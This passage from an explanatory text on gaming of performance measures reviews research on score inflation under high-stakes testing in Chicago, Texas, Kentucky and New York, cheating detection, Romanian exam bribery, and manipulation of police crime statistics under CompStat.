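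Koretz judges test preparation by whether the gains carry over to other measures of the subject and to life outside school. Better teaching and reasonable extra work usually meet this standard, and coaching usually doesn't. Reallocation produces real learning in one part of the subject, possibly at the expense of another. To find out how much each contributed to a rise in scores, researchers need either a second test or a close look at the questions, and in Chicago they had both.

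### Chicago after 1996

Chicago was the first large urban school district in America to introduce high-stakes testing. The district had long given its pupils the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. From the 1996–97 school year, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on it in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Those who fell short attended six weeks of summer school and retook the test, and most who failed again repeated the year. In 1997 nearly half of the third graders subject to the rule had to attend summer school, and roughly 20 per cent of third graders were still in third grade that autumn.

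The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils met national norms in reading. It could dismiss or reassign staff at schools on probation that did not improve enough. In the first year it put 71 elementary schools on probation, and their teachers reported being extremely worried about their jobs.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob used the records of pupils tested between 1993 and 1996 to predict how later pupils would have scored under the old rules, given their backgrounds, their earlier scores and the existing trend. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 above it in reading. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to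 about the 62nd.

Scores might have risen in the late 1990s anyway, because the economy was growing and the federal government was paying more attention to schools. So Jacob also compared Chicago with other Illinois districts and with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, none of which had adopted a comparable policy. Chicago's scores moved closely with theirs until 1996, then rose sharply while theirs stayed roughly level. This comparison gave slightly larger effects, about 0.35 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

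The gains were also largest in the schools under the greatest threat. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the weakest schools gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the strongest schools. Jacob advised treating the estimates for the later years as upper bounds on the effect of the incentives, partly because some pupils in those years had already attended summer school. Even so, the policy very probably raised Iowa test scores substantially.

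Chicago's pupils also took a state exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which did not affect their promotion or their school's probation after 1996. Chicago was already catching up with other urban districts on this exam before the policy, and the trend in grades 3 and 6 did not change in 1997. The trend in grade 8 changed somewhat starting in 1996, when the promotion rule first applied to eighth graders. After allowing for earlier trends and differences between the districts, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered Chicago's state scores.

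Jacob was cautious about reading this as score inflation, although the evidence looks strong. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, his summary of the research for general readers in Education Next, he explained that the two exams differed in content. The Iowa test gave more weight to computation, and the state exam to problem-solving. The state reading passages were longer, and a question on them could have several correct answers. Pupils might also have stopped trying on the state exam because it no longer mattered, in which case their state scores would have lagged even if they had learned as much as their Iowa scores implied.

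The result also depends on the starting point. Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on both exams between the beginning and the end of the decade. Only a comparison with each exam's earlier trend shows the policy raising scores on one and not the other. But the state exam had been the more important one before 1996, because newspapers printed its results and the state used them to make a watch list of weak schools. Some of the state exam's earlier rise may therefore also have been a response to pressure. Jacob concluded that the data did not necessarily support either the view that the gains were general or the view that they were mostly inflation.

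### What the individual questions revealed

Jacob avoided some of these problems by comparing different questions within the Iowa test. Pupils improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts, 6.8 on computation, roughly 5.5 on estimation and data interpretation, and only 4.3 on problem-solving. Number concepts and computation carried considerable weight on the test.

In his working paper, Jacob makes a stricter comparison between pupils who answered identical questions in 1994 or 1996 and those who answered them in 1998. After adjusting for each question's difficulty and its position on the exam, he found that scores rose by 3.9 points on basic skills and 1.7 on more complex ones. Scores on computation with fractions rose by nearly 5.7 points, while scores on choosing a strategy for a word problem did not improve.

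Reallocation would produce this pattern, but computation may also be easier to teach than problem-solving, so a teacher who spent the same extra time on each might still see computation improve faster. Jacob mentioned ease of teaching as one reason teachers might have concentrated on these topics, but his data did not include the hours they spent on each. Low-achieving schools also improved in problem-solving and data analysis, where higher-achieving schools made little if any progress. This does not fit the common suspicion that the weakest schools did nothing but drill.

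In reading, pupils improved by about 5 points on every type of question, but they improved more on questions near the end of the exam. Comparing identical forms again, Jacob found a gain of 3.6 points on the first fifth of the exam and nearly 6.7 on the last fifth, after allowing for difficulty. Pupils who used to give up towards the end were apparently carrying on. They also left fewer questions blank, although the exam had never penalised guessing. The share of eighth graders who answered every mathematics question rose from 58 per cent in 1994 to nearly 63 per cent in 1998. Even if every additional answer was a random guess, guessing would account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the gains.

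Extra effort on the day of the test raises scores without adding to what pupils know, so the gain between the two years overstates how much they learned. This effect is separate from reallocation and coaching. Some children had stopped trying in the earlier year, which made those scores too low, so the later scores may be a more accurate measure of what pupils knew.

The policy also left out science and social studies scores, and gains in mathematics and reading were roughly two to four times as large as gains in those subjects. Low-achieving pupils did particularly badly by comparison in the uncounted subjects. Jacob took this as a sign that schools were shifting resources between subjects, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Scores in science and social studies still rose, though more slowly than they might have. Cheating and the placement of more pupils in special education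 can explain only a small part of the gains on the Iowa test.

Jacob and Koretz disagree about how to judge gains like these. Koretz had written that better mastery of the tested sample "is of no interest" unless it reflects better mastery of the domain. Jacob asked whether this applied to children who had learned to add fractions or find the main idea of a passage. He proposed judging a gain by whether it came from greater understanding of something educationally important, even if the gain did not carry over to other tests.

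Koretz's standard is the right one for a district that uses the score to judge how much mathematics its pupils know, because a narrow gain will mislead it. But a child who can now add fractions is still better off. Whether the policy helped pupils overall depends on what they would otherwise have learned in the time spent on fractions. Jacob noted that Chicago's scores on the state exam kept rising in absolute terms, which may mean that pupils gave up little other learning. However, those scores had been rising before the policy and might have risen faster without it.

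### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

When two tests differ in content, a gap between their trends is hard to interpret. Kentucky offered a better comparison because its state test in the 1990s, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, measured similar skills to the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The National Assessment is a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country, and no school or pupil is rewarded or punished for the results. According to Education Week (2008), Koretz argued that scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together.

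Kentucky's gains were substantially larger on its own test than on the national one. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how far the state gains represented real learning, and Koretz later counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature. Because the state had built its test around its standards, Kentucky is also his main evidence that aligning a test with standards does not prevent inflation.

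Teachers in Kentucky had a similar impression. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed them in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers said they had both changed their teaching broadly and prepared pupils specifically for the test. They attributed their schools' first gains much more to preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

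The gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Klein and colleagues compared four-year gains on this test with gains on the national test, both in standard deviations. In fourth-grade reading, between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.13 on the national test and pupils of colour gained 0.15, while gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Texas improved on the national test by about as much as the country as a whole.

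Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on the national test from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils elsewhere. Their gains on the state test were much larger, but a good part of the improvement was evidently real. In eighth-grade mathematics, gains on the state test were also very large, but gains on the national test barely exceeded those in the rest of the country.

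The results of the two tests differed most in the gap between white and Black pupils. On the state test the gap shrank quickly, and by 1998 it was about half as large as on the national test, where it had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority pupils might be doing more of the narrow preparation. They also noted that some pupils may have reached the top of the state test's scale. Such a ceiling would make the gap look smaller, because more white pupils would reach it. But it would also hold down the state gains, so it can't explain why those gains were so large.

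A smaller study had made them suspicious of the Texas scores. In 1997 they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. These were a science test, a mathematics test on which pupils wrote out their own answers, and a set of practical experiments. Some of the correlations were as follows.

| Tests compared | Across pupils | Across school averages |
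|---|---|---|
| Outside science test and outside mathematics test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics test and outside mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging scores over a whole school normally raises the correlation between two tests, because the good and bad luck of individual pupils cancels out. The correlation between the two outside tests rose in this way. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on the outside mathematics test, even though pupils who did well on one tended to do well on the other.

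This result could arise if schools differed greatly in how intensively they prepared for the state test. Preparation would raise a school's average on the state test but not on the outside test, just as scores stopped tracking reading in the example of coaching and lessons once teachers changed their mix of hours. But the 20 schools came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. With so few schools, chance could move a correlation by about 0.4 in either direction, which is probably not enough to hide a true correlation of 0.78 but could easily hide a moderate one.

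The Texas study came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the state's governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate. Another RAND team had just praised Texas for its results on the national assessment, where it tended to do better than other states once the team adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* described the new paper as seemingly contradicting the earlier one. The two can be reconciled, because a state can have good schools and still have a test of its own that greatly exaggerates how fast they are improving.

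### Gains that reached the national test

As president, Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act in January 2002, which spread test-based accountability across the country. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to 8 and set yearly targets for schools, with the aim of making every pupil proficient by 2013–14. Schools that received federal aid for poor pupils and kept missing the targets faced increasingly severe sanctions, including having staff replaced.

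If schools had responded only with coaching and narrow reallocation, the law should have had little effect on the national assessment, which carried no such consequences. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, tested this with state averages up to 2007. Nearly every public school came under the law at once, so they could not simply compare schools with and without it. Instead they used the fact that some states already had similar policies, and should therefore have changed less in 2002. For each group of states they measured how far scores had moved from their earlier trend, and took the difference:

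effect = (departure from trend in states new to accountability) − (departure from trend in states that already had it)

For example, if scores rose 0.3 above their trend in the new states and 0.1 above it in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.2. Subtracting the second group's rise removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or new national guidelines for teaching mathematics.

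By 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by an estimated 0.22 standard deviations. The journal version, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), estimated 0.23. Scores rose near both the bottom and the top of the range. Eighth-grade mathematics scores improved less, mainly among low-achieving pupils, and fourth-grade reading scores did not improve consistently. A related paper by Dee and Jacob, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), reported that the mathematics gains were largest among younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds.

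This is the best evidence here that pressure from a test can produce learning that other tests detect. Teachers had little reason to coach pupils for the national assessment. The assessment also covers more of the subject than an ordinary exam can, because different pupils answer different questions. An earlier study with a similar design had concluded that the law had no effect. Dee and Jacob replied that this study used data only up to 2005, defined strong accountability too narrowly, and in fact found a positive but imprecisely estimated effect in fourth-grade mathematics.

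Dee and Jacob's result does not rule out score inflation on the states' own tests. Scores on a state test could have risen several times as much as scores on the national one, as happened in Texas, and the estimate of 0.22 would be the same. Nor can we tell from an average how schools divided their attention among pupils. They cite a study of Chicago by Neal and Schanzenbach, in which pupils close to the proficiency threshold improved after the law came in, while those at the bottom did no better or did worse. This reallocation of attention from one child to another can raise the number of pupils who pass without helping those who are furthest behind.

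## Changing the answers and choosing who is tested

A teacher who drills fractions or spends extra time on pupils near the pass mark is still teaching. A school can also raise its results without any teaching, by correcting wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets or keeping its weakest pupils out of the test.

Staff in Chicago's schools had several chances to alter answers in the 1990s. The Iowa test usually reached schools a week or two before pupils took it. Third-grade teachers could supervise their own pupils, while other teachers swapped classes. Afterwards, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones before sending them to the district for scoring.

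### Finding altered answers

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for this kind of cheating in the reading and mathematics answers of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. They had each pupil's answer to each question but not the answer sheets, so they could not check for erasures. They looked instead at how a class's scores changed over time and at odd patterns in its answers.

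Altering answers raises scores for one year only. The pupils have learned nothing extra, so unless their next teacher also cheats, the gain disappears the following spring. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils gained this year, ranked it again by how much the same pupils gained the next year, and combined the two:

score fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

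A class that ranks at 0.5 in both years gets 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next gets 0.98² + (1 − 0.05)², or about 1.86, which is close to the maximum of 2. An excellent teacher's class might rank at 0.98 and then at 0.5, which gives about 1.21.

Luck can also produce a big gain followed by a loss, so Jacob and Levitt examined the pupils' answers. They used each pupil's background and scores in other years to estimate how likely that pupil was to choose each answer to each question, then looked for four signs of tampering.

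The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. Fifteen pupils in a weak class all getting the last five questions right would look suspicious, whereas ten bright pupils all getting the first five right would not, because the early questions are usually easy. A more careful teacher might skip some questions, so they also measured how closely pupils' answers agreed over the whole test. Answers can agree for innocent reasons, such as the teacher emphasising certain topics, so they checked whether the agreement was extreme on a few questions and ordinary on the others. Finally, they checked whether pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right more often than others in the city with the same total score.

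In one class where cheating was suspected, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class made 1.7 years' progress in one year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores then fell. The few pupils who did not share the nine answers made normal progress in both years.

Some honest classes will have both strange answers and a strange jump in scores. Jacob and Levitt used classes with fairly ordinary results to estimate how often this happens by chance, and counted only the excess:

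cheating classes ≈ classes with both signs − classes expected to have both by chance

Suppose 3 per cent of honest classes have a sharp rise and fall in scores, 4 per cent have odd answers, and the two are unrelated. Then about 1.2 in every 1,000 honest classes will have both. If a district with 1,000 classes finds 13 with both, about 12 have probably cheated, though the district can't be sure which.

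By this method, teachers or administrators cheated in about 200 of the sampled classes each year, or 4 to 5 per cent. On any single test the rate was 1 to 2 per cent.

Jacob and Levitt consider 4 to 5 per cent a minimum. To test how much cheating their method missed, they altered real answers and ran the method on them. When they changed six answers for half of a class, it caught just over half of the crude cases and more than a third of the careful ones. When they changed three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught fewer than 4 per cent. They also ignored teachers who had only filled in blanks with guesses, which seemed to be common. The method would also have wrongly flagged nearly 40 per cent of honest teachers whose pupils made well over two years' progress in one year, but only about one class in 1,000 gained that much.

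The best reason to trust the estimate is that suspected cheating was more common where teachers had more to gain from it or could do it more easily. After Chicago introduced its promotion and probation rules in 1996, it rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in average or stronger classes. It was less common where teachers had less to gain, as in classes where the district left more pupils' scores out of its official figures, and where cheating was harder, as in mixed-grade classes that took two different exams at once. Third grade, where teachers could supervise their own pupils, had the highest rate. If the method had only been flagging unusual but honest classes, there would be little reason to expect this pattern.

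### The retest of 2002

Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's public schools, read this research and invited the two economists to help choose classes for the district's annual retests. Three to four weeks after the spring 2002 test, trained district staff gave 117 classes a *guarded retest*, a different version of the test given under close supervision so that nobody could alter the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2002) reported the results in *Catching Cheating Teachers*.

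The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt had to choose classes to retest using the current year's gains and answers. They suspected cheating in 76 of the 117 classes they chose. Of these, 51 had large gains and suspicious answers. Another 21 had suspicious answers without large gains, which could mean that a weak teacher was covering up how little the pupils had learned. Anonymous tips had named the other four. For comparison, the retest also included 17 classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and 24 chosen at random.

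The table shows average reading results in points on the test's scale. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. Each random class took only one part of the test, so the row for those classes combines reading and mathematics.

| Classes | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
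| No large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Large gains, clean answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost slightly more than a year's progress, which left them with about as much progress as the random classes. The classes with suspicious answers and no large gains are in some ways more troubling, because they had looked normal on the original test when their pupils had made only about half a year's progress. Without the retest, the district would have had no reason to think these children needed help.

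Pupils may not have tried as hard on the retest, since the staff told them that it would not affect them. But every class was told this, and the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points. A class picked for its large gain probably also had some good luck, so we should expect it to do worse the second time. The retest included classes with large gains and clean answers to test this. In reading the comparison is imperfect, because the clean classes' original gain was much smaller than that of the suspicious classes. In mathematics the clean and suspicious classes had similar original gains, of 28.8 and 30.0 points. The clean classes lost 3.3 points on the retest and the suspicious ones lost 10.7, so luck and lack of effort can explain only a small part of the suspicious classes' fall.

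The retest also showed which signs of tampering were the most useful. Classes in the top 1 per cent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than classes without that sign. Blocks of identical answers predicted a loss of only about 3 points.

In 29 classes the fall averaged more than a full year's progress, and the district began investigating them. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one time in the previous decade that the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. Most of the cases seemed to involve individual teachers, but in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators.

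A guarded retest removes gains that came from altered answers. Chicago's retest used a different version of the test, so it also removed much of the benefit of having seen the original questions. But a retest like this can't remove the effect of coaching, because a pupil who has learned to eliminate wrong options, or has practised the topics that the Iowa test favours, keeps that advantage on the next version. Jacob and Levitt labelled the 17 classes with large gains and clean answers "good teachers". They may have been right, but some of those teachers could have produced the gains by thorough coaching. To find out, the district would have had to give the pupils a different kind of test.

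### Too many scores at the pass mark

The Chicago method needs several years of detailed answers. When an exam has a pass mark, tampering can show up in a simple count of how many pupils got each score. The sign is *bunching*, where too many results fall at or just above the pass mark and too few fall just below it.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied bunching in New York City pupils' scores on the Regents examinations, which pupils in the state must pass in five core subjects to graduate from high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100. A pupil needed 65 in each subject for the standard diploma, or 55 for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams, including essays and other open questions.

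When hundreds of thousands of pupils take a test, the number at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the numbers away from the cut-offs and used it to estimate how many pupils should have received each score near them. Suppose the cut-off is 65 and the curve predicts 100 pupils at each score from 60 to 65. If the records show 60 pupils at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at 65, there are 200 fewer pupils than predicted below the cut-off and 200 more at it. Teachers have apparently raised 200 of the 500 scores that should have fallen just short. The counts can't be used to identify which 200 of the 300 pupils at 65 had their scores raised.

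Good teaching would not produce this pattern, because it would raise different pupils' scores by different amounts. Pupils also could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted marks into final scores.

Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6 per cent of all core exams. In mathematics and science, nearly all the extra scores sat exactly on the cut-off. State rules required schools to mark papers in these subjects a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, so teachers might have been correcting real mistakes, but real corrections would have lowered some scores and taken others well past the cut-off. At best, teachers were correcting mistakes only when this turned a fail into a pass, and only by as much as the pupil needed. The state's tests for younger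 pupils in the city, which also had important cut-offs but were marked centrally, showed no bunching.

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. That May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. In schools that would later join a trial of central marking, teachers inflated 73 per cent of near-miss scores in June 2010 and 17 per cent in June 2011. In the other schools the share fell from 62 to 13 per cent. The trial began in 2012, with teachers from other schools marking the papers. By June, inflation had practically vanished in the trial schools but remained at about 12 per cent elsewhere. It disappeared from those schools too in 2013, when all schools adopted central marking. The ban on re-marking therefore removed most of the problem and central marking removed the rest, although nobody tried central marking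 without the ban.

### Teachers who wanted pupils to pass

Campbell's law predicts more distortion when more depends on a measure, but Dee and colleagues found no sign that score inflation increased with the pressure on teachers. It should have increased if teachers were protecting their schools or their pay. Teachers inflated about 60 per cent of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability systems began, and about 42 per cent after both were in place. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated almost exactly the same share as schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment that paid staff partly for exam results, the schools with bonuses inflated slightly less than those without.

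Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. This still counts as an adversarial failure, even if the motive was unselfish, because the teachers knew the cut-off, had an aim that the state did not share, and manipulated scores to achieve it. They evidently acted because of what the exam meant for the pupil, so lowering the stakes for the school would probably not have stopped them.

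This differs from Chicago, where cheating rose with the pressure on schools and pupils. Marking an essay also takes judgement, so a teacher can add a mark without feeling dishonest. That is harder when rubbing out a child's answer and filling in another. In New York, score inflation was somewhat less common in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more.

A false score could also change a pupil's future without changing what the pupil knew, because it decided whether the pupil had to retake the exam. Dee and colleagues measured this effect by comparing pupils near the pass mark with pupils well above it, before and after the reforms. An inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, although this estimate is much less precise.

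These averages combine four groups of pupils. Of those who failed because teachers could no longer inflate their scores, roughly half retook the exam, passed and graduated anyway. Another 23 per cent would not have graduated either way. About 17 per cent never graduated but would have with an inflated score. The remaining 10 per cent studied the material again, passed, and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. So the inflation kept some pupils from dropping out and let others move on without mathematics they would have needed later. Dee and colleagues estimated that the inflation added about 1,000 graduates a year in the city.

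### Cameras in Romania

Many pupils in Romania paid for inflated results in the Baccalaureate, the national school-leaving exam that largely decides who can go to university. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) described two kinds of bribe. Classes often collected money to pay exam supervisors to ignore cheating or even help with it. Richer families also privately paid examiners large sums to raise a pupil's score or swap the paper for a correct one. In 2010, after the government had cut public-sector wages by 25 per cent, so many pupils handed in identical answers that the press called that year's Baccalaureate the "Xeroxed exam".

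The government responded in 2011 by threatening corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and by barring pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for more than a year. Just over half of the counties also installed cameras in their exam centres that year, and the rest did so in 2012. By then the average pass rate was little more than half its 2009 level.

Borcan and colleagues used the staggered arrival of the cameras to separate their effect from that of the threats. Results fell everywhere in 2011, but further in counties with cameras. The cameras reduced a pupil's chance of passing by an additional 9.5 percentage points. Pupils had probably not suddenly become weaker, because scores did not fall on the oral exam in Romanian, which no longer counted towards the overall result and so gave nobody a reason to pay a bribe. The effect of the threats is harder to measure because they began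 across the whole country at once.

The gap between poor pupils and others widened under honest marking, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. They had expected honest marking to help poor pupils catch up, because bribes cost money. At one elite university, the cameras also reduced poor applicants' chances of getting a place.

The two kinds of bribe may explain this. A camera in an exam room can stop a class from paying its supervisors, but it can't record a private payment to an examiner. If richer families kept making such payments, the campaign removed the cheating that poor pupils could afford but left some of the more expensive kind, and poor pupils may have lost ground as a result.

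### Pupils near the line and pupils left out

A pass mark can also distort the work of teachers who never alter a score. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's score by 5 points. Taking a pupil from 57 to 62 adds one pass, while taking another from 30 to 35, or from 80 to 85, adds none. Time spent with any of these pupils has the same goal weight, because each would learn just as much, but only time spent with the first has any metric weight.

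That would account for the improvement that Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, found among Chicago pupils close to the threshold but not among those at the bottom. Evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed. Sixth graders showed a related pattern after the 1996 reform. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. Lowering it would bring more weak pupils within reach of passing but give teachers less reason to help those already above it. A guarded retest would not detect this uneven attention, because every score is accurate.

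Schools can also raise the pass rate by exempting pupils who would fail, much as American police forces raised their clearance rates by not recording unsolved crimes.

In Chicago, pupils in special education were exempt from most of the usual testing and reporting. After the 1996 reform, the share of pupils placed in special education or excluded from testing rose substantially. Jacob attributed the rise to teachers responding strategically. He also found that schools began holding back more pupils in grades the promotion rule did not cover, which gave those pupils an extra year before they reached a grade it did cover.

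Exempting a pupil by placing them in special education removes a score from the average, but it also changes how the pupil spends the school day. Some of these children may have needed the extra help, and the new rules may have made teachers notice them. For others, the placement may have meant easier work and lower expectations. Chicago's figures don't show how many children were in each group, but a study of Texas followed pupils long enough to show what may have happened to them.

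### Two ratings in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas began rating its high schools as Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, based on the share of tenth graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and a Low-Performing school faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. To avoid that rating, a school needed a pass rate of at least 25 per cent in 1995, and the standard rose by five percentage points a year until it reached 50 per cent in 2000.

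*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) used these changes to compare different year groups at the same school. Teachers faced little pressure from a year group that could easily meet the standard, but more from one that was close to the line. The study followed five year groups, who started high school between 1995 and 1999, through college and into work. It counted each pupil under the first high school they attended, so a school could not improve its results in the study by transferring weak pupils elsewhere.

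Pupils scored higher in tenth-grade mathematics and were more likely to finish high school on time when their school was at risk of a Low-Performing rating. They also earned more mathematics credits, including in courses beyond the level of the exam. Later they were more likely to attend a four-year college and to complete a degree, and at 25 they earned about 1 per cent more, which is about the same benefit as having a teacher one standard deviation better than average. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had scored poorly in eighth grade.

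The results were quite different at schools close to the higher Recognized rating, where the pressure to reach it had no effect on test scores on average. Low-scoring pupils at these schools took fewer mathematics credits, got less education and earned less as young adults. Deming and colleagues found strong but indirect evidence that the schools had exempted these pupils from the exam by classifying them as eligible for special education.

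Both groups of schools faced the same exam, and both could have taught their weak pupils or exempted them. Arithmetic may help explain why they chose differently. Suppose that 40 out of 100 pupils pass and the school needs 45 per cent. It can get five more pupils to pass, or it can exempt 12 of those who fail, since 40 out of 88 is just over 45 per cent. If 75 pupils pass and the school needs 80 per cent, it can get five more to pass or exempt only seven. A school where most pupils already pass therefore needs fewer exemptions to match the same gain from teaching. Texas also based each school's rating on the lowest pass rate in any subject among several groups of pupils, such as Hispanic or low-income pupils, so exempting even two or three members of a small group could raise the school's rating.

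The content of the exam probably mattered too. According to one analysis, the tenth-grade mathematics test was at about an eighth-grade level by national standards. A school that had to get many more weak pupils to pass was teaching them basic mathematics they would need anyway. The comparison with the national test showed that Texas's own test scores exaggerated how fast its pupils were improving, but some of the effort behind those scores still had value years later.

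The comparison shows that the average effect of a target can hide opposite effects on different pupils. A weak pupil could gain at a school that needed him to pass and lose at one that could more easily leave him out of the count. Because the comparison is between schools under more and less pressure within one system, it can't show whether Texas pupils as a whole were better off than they would have been without ratings.

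## Crime figures recorded by the police who are judged on them

Many police forces record the crime figures they are judged on, much as New York's teachers marked exams that decided their own pupils' futures until the state gave the marking to teachers from other schools. In these forces, officers write the crime reports, their supervisors decide which offence each report describes, and senior officers judge those supervisors by the totals.

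The goal is a safe city, and the proxy is recorded crime. Recorded crime becomes a target when a chief promotes or demotes commanders according to it. Unlike a school, which wants its test scores to rise, a commander wants recorded crime to fall, and anything that keeps an offence out of the records lowers the total.

### From a victim to a statistic

Suppose somebody hits a man with a bottle outside a bar in Washington, D.C. The man first decides whether to tell the police. Fewer than half of the victims of violent crime in America do, according to the federal government's National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of people about crimes committed against them. If he calls, a dispatcher logs the call and sends an officer, who decides whether to record an offence and, if so, which one.

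The D.C. Office of the Inspector General, in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), described how an officer's report enters the crime figures. A sergeant or lieutenant checks the report and can send it back for correction. Specialist branches also look at homicides and sexual assaults. An approved report then feeds the public website and the daily crime figures, which cover nine categories of offence and count only the most serious offence in each incident. An attack counts towards the city's published total for violent crime if the officer chose "assault with a dangerous weapon", but not if he chose "felony assault", a lesser offence outside the nine categories. A later arrest may clear the case and raise the clearance rate, which Campbell had already found police departments manipulating.

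The whole path fits into one line:

published crimes = crimes committed × share that victims report × share of reports that police record × share of records in a published category

If 1,000 crimes occur and the shares are 50, 80 and 90 per cent, the police publish 360. They control the last two shares directly. They also influence the first, because a victim whom an officer has dismissed may not report the next crime.

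If the police fail to record a fifth of reported crimes every year, their total is always too low, but its percentage change is correct. The trend is wrong only when the share of crimes missing from the figures changes.

People can also disagree in good faith about how to classify a crime. Witnesses change their stories, and camera footage may show that a reported robbery was something else. Legal definitions also differ, so D.C. law may treat an attack with pepper spray as a simple assault while the FBI's rules make it an aggravated one. For 2025, the department's website showed 126 homicides and the FBI's system showed 116, and the inspector general considered both correct under their own rules. A changed classification is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless somebody compares it with the facts of the case.

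### Figures that move when crime does not

Recorded crime can fall without anyone altering the records. Suppose there are still 1,000 crimes, but the share that victims report drops from 50 to 40 per cent because people have lost faith in the police or can't get through on the phone. If the police still record 72 per cent of reports, the published total falls by 20 per cent, from 360 to 288. This is a causal proxy failure. A chief who closed police station counters to save money might sincerely take credit for the fall, believing that crime had dropped.

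Better police work can make crime appear to rise. If officers start recording 95 per cent of reports instead of 80, the published total rises from 360 to about 428 from the same number of reports. For some offences the count mostly measures police activity. People don't report their own drug possession, so the number of recorded cases depends largely on how many people officers search.

A commander who wants a lower number can exploit the same weaknesses. He can discourage victims from making complaints, leave complaints unrecorded, or downgrade them to lesser offences that the published figures exclude. Downgrading is record alteration when the new category doesn't fit the facts.

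### CompStat in New York

The New York Police Department gave crime figures much more importance in the 1990s through a system called CompStat. Commanders had to collect accurate and timely information about crime, send officers quickly to where they were needed, use effective tactics and follow up on the results. At regular meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the figures for their areas. Washington began adopting parts of the model in 2002.

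CompStat uses the same crime figures in two ways. Sending patrols to the streets with the most robberies is selection, and it works even with incomplete data as long as the worst streets still have the highest counts. Holding commanders responsible for the totals gives the people who supply the data a reason to change it.

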